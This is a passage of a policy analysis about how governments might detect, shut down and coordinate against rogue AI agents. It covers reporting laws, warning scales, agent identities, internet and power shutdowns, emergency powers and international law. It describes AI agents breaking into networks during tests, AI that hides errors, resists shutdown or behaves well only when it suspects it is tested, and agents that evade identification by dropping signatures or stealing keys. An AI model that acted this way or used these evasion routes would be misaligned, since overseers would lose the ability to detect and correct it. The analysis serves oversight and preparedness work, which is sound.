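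A game like this is good for finding out what decision-makers ask for and don't have, and it can expose a conflict between two plans that each look sensible on paper. It can't show how likely such an attack is. It also can't show how long attribution would take, because the organisers of Robot Insurgency announced the answer after a fictional week. The results don't show what a real cabinet would do either, since only 17 of the 50 players across the four runs were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts, and one run included only one official.

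The design could also have encouraged players to think of AI. RAND invited people who had worked on AI policy or taken an interest in it, and the attack turned out to be the work of AI agents. A useful variation would give half the groups the same opening and then reveal that the cause was a faulty software update. If those groups had already recommended strikes or national shutdowns, RAND would learn something about the harm false alarms can do.

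### Who has to report, and to whom

Two American states and the EU already have laws that require frontier developers to report some incidents.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and makes a catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, police or another suitable authority |
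| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

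California and New York law would probably not have required a report of the Medicare break-in, because it hurt nobody and was far from catastrophic. The EU's voluntary code is broader and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but it is doubtful that a minor intrusion in Australia by an unreleased model would count as serious.

None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim. California also exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year. A water utility in country C would therefore hear about an incident only if the developer volunteered the information or a foreign government passed it on. Ordinary data-breach laws don't solve the problem, because they mostly require the breached organisation to report, and it may not have noticed the breach.

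These deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident or recognises its model's part in it, so a company that rarely checks its logs has less to report. Australia expects to protect companies that report promptly from some penalties, which would encourage them to disclose the incidents they find but give them little reason to look for more. A better law would also require developers to monitor agents with internet access as they run, keep the logs, and warn victims directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

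### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies try to predict an attack by listing in advance the preparations an enemy would have to make, such as moving fuel and field hospitals to a border, and then watching for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes using this method, called indications and warning, for AI. It lists seven indicators. One is unauthorised resource acquisition, for example when an agent obtains permissions or computing access that nobody gave it. Another is self-preserving behaviour, such as hiding errors or resisting a shutdown.

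A scale then turns the observations into a warning level. At level 0, nobody has seen any indicators, and at level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 3 means that several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes cases with measurable harm and cases where at least three indicators appear together. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system. An agreed scale could prevent some of November's confusion, because an official would have to name the indicator instead of repeating an acquaintance's theory.

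The scale is harder to apply to the events of summer 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, which suggests level 1, but they did measurable harm to a real company, which suggests level 4. The institute would have to decide whether the level depends on where the agent was running or on where the damage occurred. Basing it on where the damage occurred is more useful to a government that has to protect people from tests run by others.

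The method also works badly against an AI that hides what it is doing. Deception is one of the seven indicators, but successful deception goes unobserved, so level 0 could mean either that nothing is wrong or that the AI is hiding it well. Governments should therefore give most weight to signs that an AI would find hard to hide, such as the chips and electricity that someone has to supply for it to run large numbers of copies. Good behavior in tests is weaker evidence, because an AI can behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

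People can see a warning sign and still misread it. In 1973, Israeli intelligence saw Egyptian forces massing near the Suez Canal and took it for another exercise. An engineer who has seen many harmless alerts may likewise dismiss a real one. According to Axios, OpenAI's staff traced the alert of June 27 to agents moving through the company's network, then let the test continue.

### Verifiable identities for agents

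In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, linked to information that anyone dealing with that instance could look up. After an incident, the victim would know whom to contact, and investigators would have a starting point.

Cryptographic signatures would make such an identity hard to forge, because signing an agent's requests requires a secret key kept by the company that runs it. A website checks each signature against a public key that the company has published. If OpenAI had signed all the traffic from its tests, Services Australia could have used its own logs to trace the June break-in to the company, provided someone checked them.

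An agent can hide by leaving out the signature and posing as a person using a browser. It might also steal another agent's key, as July's agents used credentials that people had left exposed. A developer can make this harder by adding the signature where traffic leaves its network, so that the agent never handles the key. But this fails if the agent finds another way out, and it does nothing about an open-weight model on a rented server.

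Identities are more useful for deciding which agents to let in. The water utility could block every agent without a recognised signature from entering its control network, which few people or machines need to access. This would be harder for a public website, which would have to ask all its human visitors to prove that they are human. That would reduce their privacy and keep some of them out.

### Testing how quickly a country notices

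Governments could run an exercise to test how well they detect AI intrusions. Suppose 40 public agencies agree to take part without knowing the date. In 20 of them, testers let a supervised AI agent break into a decoy server. In the other 20, they stage an ordinary fault. The testers record when each agency notices a problem and whether it suspects an AI. For the 20 with a break-in, they also record how long the agency takes to identify the agent's operator.

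If none of the first 20 agencies noticed the agent, the government could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of similar agencies would notice it. It would then depend almost entirely on developers for warnings, and its first demand should be that they notify it directly. If most agencies noticed within a day but couldn't identify the operator, quick access to cloud companies' records would be more useful. If many of the other 20 agencies blamed AI for a staged router failure, their staff would need practice in ruling out ordinary causes before the agencies got any new shutdown powers.

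## Could such a system be shut down, and at what cost?

Once a government knows that an AI agent is doing harm, someone has to stop it without causing more damage than the agent would. Shutting down one model may cost little more than its developer's revenue, but cutting off a region's electricity would kill people and might not stop the agent.

### One model, one account, one building

The least disruptive measure is for a developer to stop its own model. Every request to a hosted model goes through the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse new requests and end running sessions within minutes. To do this, the developer has to know which model is responsible, and its off switch has to cover every version, including those only its researchers use. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find the last version of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in.

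A large test of such a switch came in June 2026, although neither model involved was out of control. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived by letter at 5.21pm on Friday, June 12, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that they stayed off for 18 days.

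The order was meant to keep attackers from using the models, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that it hurt the people who used them for defence. The government later exempted a list of organisations and their foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. Writing such a list in advance would make the next shutdown less harmful, because hospitals and security firms could keep using the model after everyone else loses access.

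A developer can't shut the system down alone once copies run on other people's computers. If those computers are rented, the cloud company can close the account, but it needs to know which account to close and have someone on duty who is allowed to close it. This gets harder as the agent spreads. If copies run at ten cloud companies and each company has an independent 90% chance of closing the right account within an hour, all ten succeed only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a surviving copy can open new accounts. Copies on hijacked machines can't be stopped this way because they have no account to close.

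Cutting power to a data centre stops an AI system running there, even if nobody knows which of the centre's thousands of customers is running it. Large data centres have batteries and diesel generators, often with a day or more of fuel, so someone also has to enter the building and stop the generators. Every other customer goes offline too, perhaps including a hospital that keeps its records there. A state can only do this on its own territory, and it is probably too late once copies of the system are running in many buildings.

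### Vermeer's options for an AI that has spread worldwide

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much worse situation, in which an AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He finds three measures that could work globally and that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres.

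**AI against AI.** To remove a rogue AI, Gruetzemacher would rather use an AI that hunts it down and "digital vermin" that compete with it for computing power. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers. Vermeer thinks this is achievable, since the rogue AI would already have shown that AI can do it.

The hunter would also have to beat an adaptable opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer isn't sure it could do both. Restrictions that keep it under control may also make it lose. But its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on computing power from hijacked machines. The vermin would ideally have an off switch so people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than his other options, but still "highly speculative".

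A global internet shutdown would stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. The internet consists of many separate networks that exchange information about which routes lead where. One of three ways to shut it down could be for the companies that run its largest long-distance networks to withdraw their routes all at once, which would make nearly all of it unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change.

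The government could instead try to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of this system, and nine of them are based in the United States. Vermeer thinks this might be easier, but other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI might not need the names, because it could use the numerical addresses directly.

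Finally, people could physically disconnect cables. There are more than 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic and over 600 undersea cables, including planned ones. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange sites and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still carry some. A complete disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, which Vermeer considers infeasible. None of the three methods would delete any copies of the system, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet.

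A nuclear warhead detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces a voltage in wires and circuits. The pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across one centimetre of wire, enough to destroy some small components. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Vermeer says nobody could know the real effect without trying it.

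Covering a large area would also take many detonations. One detonation produces a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take 150 detonations (15 million ÷ 100,000), with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulse would probably damage power grids more reliably than computers, so it could hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might take it for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting the targets' power would be better if the targets are known.

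Vermeer suggests that the three could work as layers, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse as a last resort. But a hunting AI has to travel over the same networks that the shutdown would cut. He mainly concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. These conclusions agree with Gruetzemacher's work on incident management, but the two sources aren't fully independent, because Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's study.

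Vermeer's pessimism depends partly on how clever the AI is. An AI that can set up its own routes around a broken network would survive measures that would stop July's agents, one of which mistook a dead connection for a busy server. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher points out that a partial shutdown can still be disruptive, although he expects the AI to keep spreading.

A single country can also disconnect itself, which Vermeer doesn't assess because the effect isn't global. In January 2011, Egypt's government took nearly the whole country offline within hours by ordering a handful of internet providers to cut service. The OECD estimated that the five-day shutdown cost at least $90 million. Country C could use the same method to protect its pumps from an agent abroad, but not from copies already inside the country. Such a shutdown would cost far more today because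 shops and banks depend much more on the internet.

### What past disruptions cost

No government has ever shut down a country's infrastructure to contain an AI, so the cost has to come from other disruptions.

| Disruption | What stopped working | For how long | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Computers at companies worldwide | Days to weeks | About $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | Hours to days | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
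| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Electricity in mainland Spain and Portugal | Up to about 16 hours | €1.6 billion in Spain |

The estimates come from the White House, the insurance firm Parametrix and Spain's main employers' federation. They count different things, so they are only rough guides.

NotPetya, a worm that made computers unusable, is the best guide to how much work it takes to wipe and rebuild infected networks. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It had lost nearly every copy of the records that control access to its network, and recovered them only because an office in Ghana still had a copy, having been knocked offline by a power cut before the worm reached it. A planned disconnection should take less work per machine because it leaves the data intact. But if a whole country had to rebuild at once, every company would compete for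 the same engineers.

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage resembled a sudden loss of office computers, though it affected less than 1% of the world's Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many computers by hand. An outage ten times as large would probably cost more than ten times as much, because customers of a closed business, who in 2024 could often go to one that was still open, would have fewer alternatives. Repairs were also easier than they would be after an AI attack, because engineers soon knew the cause and nobody was trying to undo their work.

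The Iberian blackout is the closest comparison for cutting off electricity. Spain's economy produces about €4.4 billion a day, so the employers' estimate of the losses equals a little over a third of a day's output. At least seven people died, some of them because breathing equipment failed or generators gave off fumes. France and Morocco supplied electricity for Spain's restart, but if several countries shut down at once, there might be nobody to help.

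The harm from a blackout also grows faster than its length. Phone masts may have batteries for a few hours and hospitals fuel for a few days, so one week-long blackout does much more harm than seven separate one-day blackouts. Ten days without economic output would cost Spain €44 billion, not counting the deaths.

The best evidence on shutdowns that last months comes from models of the food supply. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2025), whom Gruetzemacher cites, modelled trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans after a global loss of infrastructure. In the model, most countries lost roughly a quarter to half of their imports because farms everywhere produced less without modern fertiliser, fuel and machinery. Such losses are a risk of Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures, not of a two-day network shutdown, which would hardly affect a harvest. But a short shutdown could leave supermarket shelves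 empty while warehouses were full, because supermarkets order stock by computer and hold only a few days' supply of many foods. The model wasn't built to study this problem.

### A rule for deciding

A government can weigh these costs against the threat with a simple rule. It should act if

p × e × H > C

where p is the chance that the threat is real, e the chance that containment works, H the harm it would prevent and C what it costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is $500 billion, e is 0.4 and C is $50 billion. Then p has to exceed 50 ÷ (0.4 × 500), or 0.25. The government should act if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the threat is real.

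This table shows how the required probability changes if H stays at $500 billion:

| Cost of containment | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| $20 billion | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| $5 billion | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |

Waiting for better evidence raises p if the threat is real, but it lowers e because the AI keeps spreading. Suppose p is 0.15 and e is 0.4 on the first day. The expected benefit of a shutdown is $30 billion, so it isn't worthwhile if it costs $50 billion. Two days later, investigators have raised p to 0.4, but the AI has spread and e has fallen to 0.2. The expected benefit is now $40 billion, still less than the shutdown would cost.

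If the same shutdown cost $20 billion instead of $50 billion, the government could have acted on the first day. The strongest argument for reserves of food, medicine and power is that they make a shutdown less harmful, so the government can order one on weaker evidence. The $50 billion might consist of $20 billion from interrupted food supplies, $10 billion from medical harm, $15 billion from lost power and $5 billion from everything else. Reserves that prevented $12 billion of the food losses, $6 billion of the medical harm and $12 billion of the power losses would reduce the total to $20 billion.

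Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. Some countries already hold large stocks for other reasons. Switzerland requires companies to store several months' supply of basic foods and fuels, and Finland has long kept a grain reserve. For stockpiled food to reach people during a shutdown, shops need a way to sell it without card payments, and lorries need fuel from pumps that work without the network.

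Medicines are harder to store because some need refrigeration and many expire. Hospitals can keep larger stocks of the ones they use regularly and rotate them. To prepare for power cuts, they need generators, fuel deliveries that don't depend on the internet, and a list of patients who rely on equipment at home. C also depends on the season. Gruetzemacher notes that losing natural gas would be especially dangerous in a cold country in winter.

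The rule can mislead a government that considers only one measure, so officials should compare each measure with the next cheaper one instead of with doing nothing. Suppose closing cloud accounts costs $1 billion and has a 30% chance of working, while adding a national shutdown would raise the chance to 40% and the total cost to $50 billion. The shutdown adds only 10 percentage points for another $49 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if p were above 98%. If the AI had already spread so widely that closing accounts had only a 5% chance of working, the shutdown would add 35 points and be worthwhile if p were above 28%.

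The rule also works poorly when H is very large. If a minister values the possible harm at a million billion dollars because the AI might kill everyone, and e is still 0.4, the $50 billion shutdown is justified at any probability above one in 8,000. A country that followed the rule might then shut down after every plausible rumour. The rule is more useful for incidents whose harm officials can roughly estimate. For extinction, they also need an agreed standard of evidence, because nobody can reliably tell a one in 8,000 chance from a one in a million chance.

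### Who may order a shutdown

The June order showed that the US government could force a developer to turn off its best models within hours. Its legal basis is much less clear. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the goods and technology people may send abroad or share with foreigners. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible, but a Harvard Law Review blog essay doubts that letting someone use a model counts as releasing controlled technology to them, even if they could learn to imitate the model from its answers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government didn't publish the order, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description.

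Only ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the government for then using "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Rasser wants a standard way to evaluate security risks, and remedies in proportion to them. Export controls are also poorly suited to a rogue AI, because they regulate who may have access to a model, and an escaped copy can run without anyone seeking a licence.

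Several bills in Congress would create a clearer power to order a shutdown. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on July 23. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, large developers would have to keep the ability to block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable some of its functions or turn it off completely. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after certain incidents, such as when an AI sabotages a shutdown instruction, gains access to its own weights, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour.

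An order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out itself. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and later go to court, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

The bill has large gaps. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that earn the company operating them at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a qualifying incident must also happen outside structured testing, and that the system must be one the company offers to others. The law might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, because the break-in began in a test and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. It also would not give anyone a way to reach a stolen copy in country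 B or an open-weight model on a criminal's server. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wants it to pass before the new Congress meets in January.

Other proposals would give the decision to different people. Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a switch but let the developer decide when to use it. Kennedy tried to pass the bill in the Senate without a vote on September 16, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul objected because an open-ended rule might cover search engines and software that doctors use to check prescriptions. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated,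 what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could stop a dangerous training run before it produced a working system.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the government is "very unlikely" to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His doubts about speed are reasonable for an agent that has already spread, but less convincing for one that still runs on its developer's servers, since Anthropic acted on the June order the same day.

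### Limits on emergency powers

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Vague powers are easy to abuse. The advocacy group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, elections or armed conflicts. A government that wanted to silence its opponents could claim to be containing an AI, and the evidence would probably be secret. Emergency powers also tend to last. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

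The case for setting limits on shutdowns in advance is that nobody will have the time or inclination to set them during a crisis. A law could specify what evidence each kind of shutdown requires, who has to approve it and when it expires. It could also protect emergency calls, require the government to publish its reasons afterwards, and provide compensation to companies for mistakes.

One objection to careful procedures is that they take time. In the earlier invented example, in which copies double every six hours, a court that takes a day to decide will face 16 times as many copies by the time it rules. If officials have to find a judge, a minister and a committee chair on a Sunday night, the agent may have moved before they agree.

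Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets the government act first and justify itself later. Ministers can make emergency regulations immediately, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. A shutdown law could work the same way, with shorter periods for more harmful measures, such as a week for shutting down one developer's model and a day for cutting off a region's electricity.

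Automatic expiry of a shutdown order conflicts with the need to remove every copy of the AI before reconnecting networks. If the order lapses after one week but the search takes three, the AI regains network access before the search is finished. The legislature can renew the order, but it should demand evidence that the search is making progress. Otherwise, a temporary shutdown could become permanent because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone.

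Some decisions may be too urgent to wait even for ministers. Gruetzemacher suggests that operators may need standing instructions to shut down if they can't reach the people in charge. This would help if an AI had disabled government communications, but it would also let an attacker cause a blackout by cutting the phone lines. Standing instructions make more sense for disconnecting a water utility's pumps from the internet, which does little harm if done by mistake.

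### Measuring what a shutdown can do

Governments could find out much of this before an emergency. To test the narrow measures, a regulator could order a developer, without warning, to stop every copy of a harmless test model that engineers had placed across its systems, some under misleading names. Cloud companies could try the same with test accounts. If the companies found every copy within an hour in nearly all trials, a state could rely on narrow measures for most incidents. If they regularly missed some, the narrow measures would be less effective than officials assumed, and officials would need to move to broader measures sooner.

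To estimate C, a willing town could disconnect its public services and shops from outside networks for a day, with hospitals and emergency calls exempt, and later try two or three days. Observers would record what failed first and how much preventing it would have cost. If most of the harm came from a few causes, such as card payments and pharmacy orders, a fairly small investment could make a national disconnection much easier to bear. If new failures kept appearing each day, ministers would know that even a well-prepared country could withstand only a short disconnection.

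## Would states act together when an incident crosses borders?

Most powers to shut down an AI system stop at the border. In the water utility example, country C can disconnect its pumps, but only country B's government can order the cloud company there to switch off the copy of the model from country A.

### What C may do if B does nothing

C can take some steps without anyone's consent. It can block traffic from the server, or from the whole of B. It can expel B's diplomats or refuse the cloud company a licence, which is unfriendly but lawful. None of this stops the copy, which can route its attack through another country.

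C's cyber agency might therefore want to break into the server and delete the copy. The first obstacle is sovereignty, the rule that only the state itself may exercise authority on its territory. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania was responsible for the deaths, because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. But the court also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel.

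Governments disagree about how sovereignty applies to computers. France treats an unauthorised intrusion by another state as a possible breach of sovereignty, while Britain has said since 2018 that no separate sovereignty rule exists in cyberspace. In practice, states can be less strict than the law. In 2019, French police took over a server in France that controlled a worm called Retadup and made the worm delete itself from about 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America, apparently without asking each country first.

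Albania lost its side of the case under a second rule, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. B has to take reasonable steps once it knows its servers are being misused, but it doesn't have to guarantee that nobody misuses them. C should send B a written warning with evidence at once, for legal as well as practical reasons, because B can hardly break this duty before it knows.

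If B ignores the warning, C may take *countermeasures*. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as interfering with the server, meant to pressure B into meeting its duty. They must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and free of armed force, and they must end once B complies. C normally has to demand compliance first, though it can skip some formalities if its rights are in urgent danger.

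### An AI that no state directs

The law is much less settled if nobody sent the agent. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for its own officials and for people it directs or controls. An agent acting on its own is neither, so C can probably complain only that A and B failed to prevent or stop the attack.

Even that complaint could be disputed. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed a norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" with computers. But the norm is voluntary, and strictly speaking only states commit such acts. France, Germany and Japan consider the duty binding in cyberspace, while the United States, Britain and Israel have said that they don't yet see enough state practice to make it so. C could cite an older case, in which a tribunal made Canada pay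 for damage that a private smelter's fumes had done to farms in Washington State. By analogy, A would have to supervise any developer whose tests could do harm abroad, but no international court has ruled on this.

C's best argument may be *necessity*. This excuses an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and doesn't seriously damage another state's essential interests. It doesn't require B to have done anything wrong, or C to know who is behind the attack. In 1967, Britain bombed the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-registered tanker stranded off Cornwall, to burn its oil before more of it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the wreck lay in international waters, whereas C's target is in a data centre that B's hospitals may also use. If C deletes the wrong files, it may lose its excuse.

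### Why A or B might refuse

**An admission can harm the developer or the state.** If A tells C that a developer has lost control of a model, the developer can expect lawsuits and lost customers. If the agent came from a secret military programme, A also reveals that the programme exists and what its agents can do.

**The host pays for the shutdown.** Suppose closing part of a data centre would cost country B $20 million and prevent $200 million of damage in country C. Together, the two countries would gain. But if B sees only a 5% chance of the same damage at home, it would be spending $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million, so it has no selfish reason to act unless C covers more than half the cost. An agreement on who pays may therefore achieve more than an appeal to solidarity.

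**Each side may suspect an attack.** If an American AI agent turned up in China's power grid, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had sent it. Believing this would be even harder if the two states had threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects. A warning is much more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker has little reason to reveal a hidden intrusion, whereas the same warning a month later looks like an excuse. Sending logs and evidence that the model has stopped also helps.

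There are also good reasons to expect some cooperation. The copy running inside B could attack B's own utilities next, and in a later incident B may be the victim and C the host. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that countries can often share research on managing AI's risks without losing much competitive advantage, and they list shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among their priorities. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei contributed to their document. But agreeing on research priorities is much easier than telling a rival about a failure.

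Cooperation also takes little effort once a channel exists. An official on duty can pass on a warning in minutes, but setting up the first contact during a crisis will require political approval.

### Channels in use and channels on paper

| Arrangement | What it can do | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts between emergency-response teams | Exchange technical warnings, ask for servers to go offline | Everyday use in ordinary cyber incidents |
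| EU cyber-crisis networks | Share warnings, coordinate national responses | Use in real incidents since 2017 |
| Police contacts under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | Preserve computer data quickly | Regular use against human criminals |
| UN directory of contact points | Help one government find the right office in another | In operation since 2024 |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Compare methods, test models together | Several joint tests, but no role in emergency response |
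| US-China incident channel | Warn each other of serious AI incidents | Announced, with no public start date |

The arrangements with the longest track records were designed to deal with human attackers. For example, a police officer in B can ask a cloud company to preserve data for a criminal investigation, but it isn't clear that there is a crime to investigate if no person intended the break-in.

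**The US-China channel** is the most important of the new ones because most frontier developers are in those two countries. The White House announced it on September 25, at the end of President Xi's state visit, together with a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. InfoCom notes that the announcement gave no start date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share.

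ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House promised the next round of the dialogue "by November" and Beijing promised it "in November". Around November 21, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had settled on November 27. Writing in Caixin on November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the round as upcoming and wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear from public reports whether the round took place.

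The presidents did meet in Shenzhen on November 19. President Trump said afterwards they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information on what these would be or when negotiations would start. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this.

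Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe what the channel still needs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government first has to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff. He considers unauthorised access by an autonomous agent a likely trigger for a warning, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would have warranted a warning by Triolo's criterion but not by Chan's.

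Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suspects that September's modest results were close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. Still, the two countries' armed forces have kept similar channels going. A group on crisis communications met in Washington on November 2 and 3, and one on dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff on permanent duty would be a safer choice than ministers for taking such calls, because answering would not be a political gesture.

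The EU has gone furthest. Operators of essential services must send an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours. A network of national response teams shares technical information, and another connects the officials who manage large crises. The EU's cybersecurity agency described the response to the WannaCry worm in 2017 as the first case of such cooperation at EU level. If A, B and C were all members, C would know whom to call, but the networks have no specific procedure for finding and deleting copies of a model.

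**The UN** has the broadest membership. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The UN's contact directory could help C find the right office in B, even in the middle of the night. The General Assembly also created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI in 2025, but neither has a role in an emergency.

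The AI safety institutes have the expertise to recognise a model from its behaviour, but most can't order anyone to switch it off. Their network began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU, but not China.

**Emergency-response teams** often get help fastest because their analysts know and trust each other, but politics affects them too. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, their worldwide association, FIRST, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

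Players in RAND's Societal Warfare games found that the United States and its allies lacked mechanisms for attributing incidents and responding to them together. The games did not include foreign cabinets, so the players may have underestimated how long allies would take to agree.

### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for almost three days. It admitted the accident only after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radiation. Experts took four weeks that summer to draft a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and states adopted it in September.

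A state must give notice of an accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material if the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. It must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what kind of accident happened, when, and where. The state then sends further details as they become available, including the likely cause, the amount and type of material, the weather, and any steps to protect people.

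States have a mixed record of notifying each other about nuclear accidents. Japan was in touch with the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima accident in 2011, though other governments later complained that information was slow and incomplete. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no country gave notice. Researchers later traced it to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied this. Because the threshold for notification is vague and the amounts that reached Europe were harmless, a government reluctant to report the release could argue that the duty to notify never applied.

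The nuclear convention also benefits from neighbours' ability to measure radiation themselves, so a government that hides an accident will probably get caught. An AI agreement would lack this advantage, because an AI agent may leave nothing that its victim notices. That makes concealment more tempting, and the agreement would depend on developers' own monitoring and logs.

The drafters accommodated military secrecy by leaving accidents with nuclear weapons out of the duty to report. States may still report them voluntarily, and all five nuclear powers of the time said they would.

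### The Conficker Working Group

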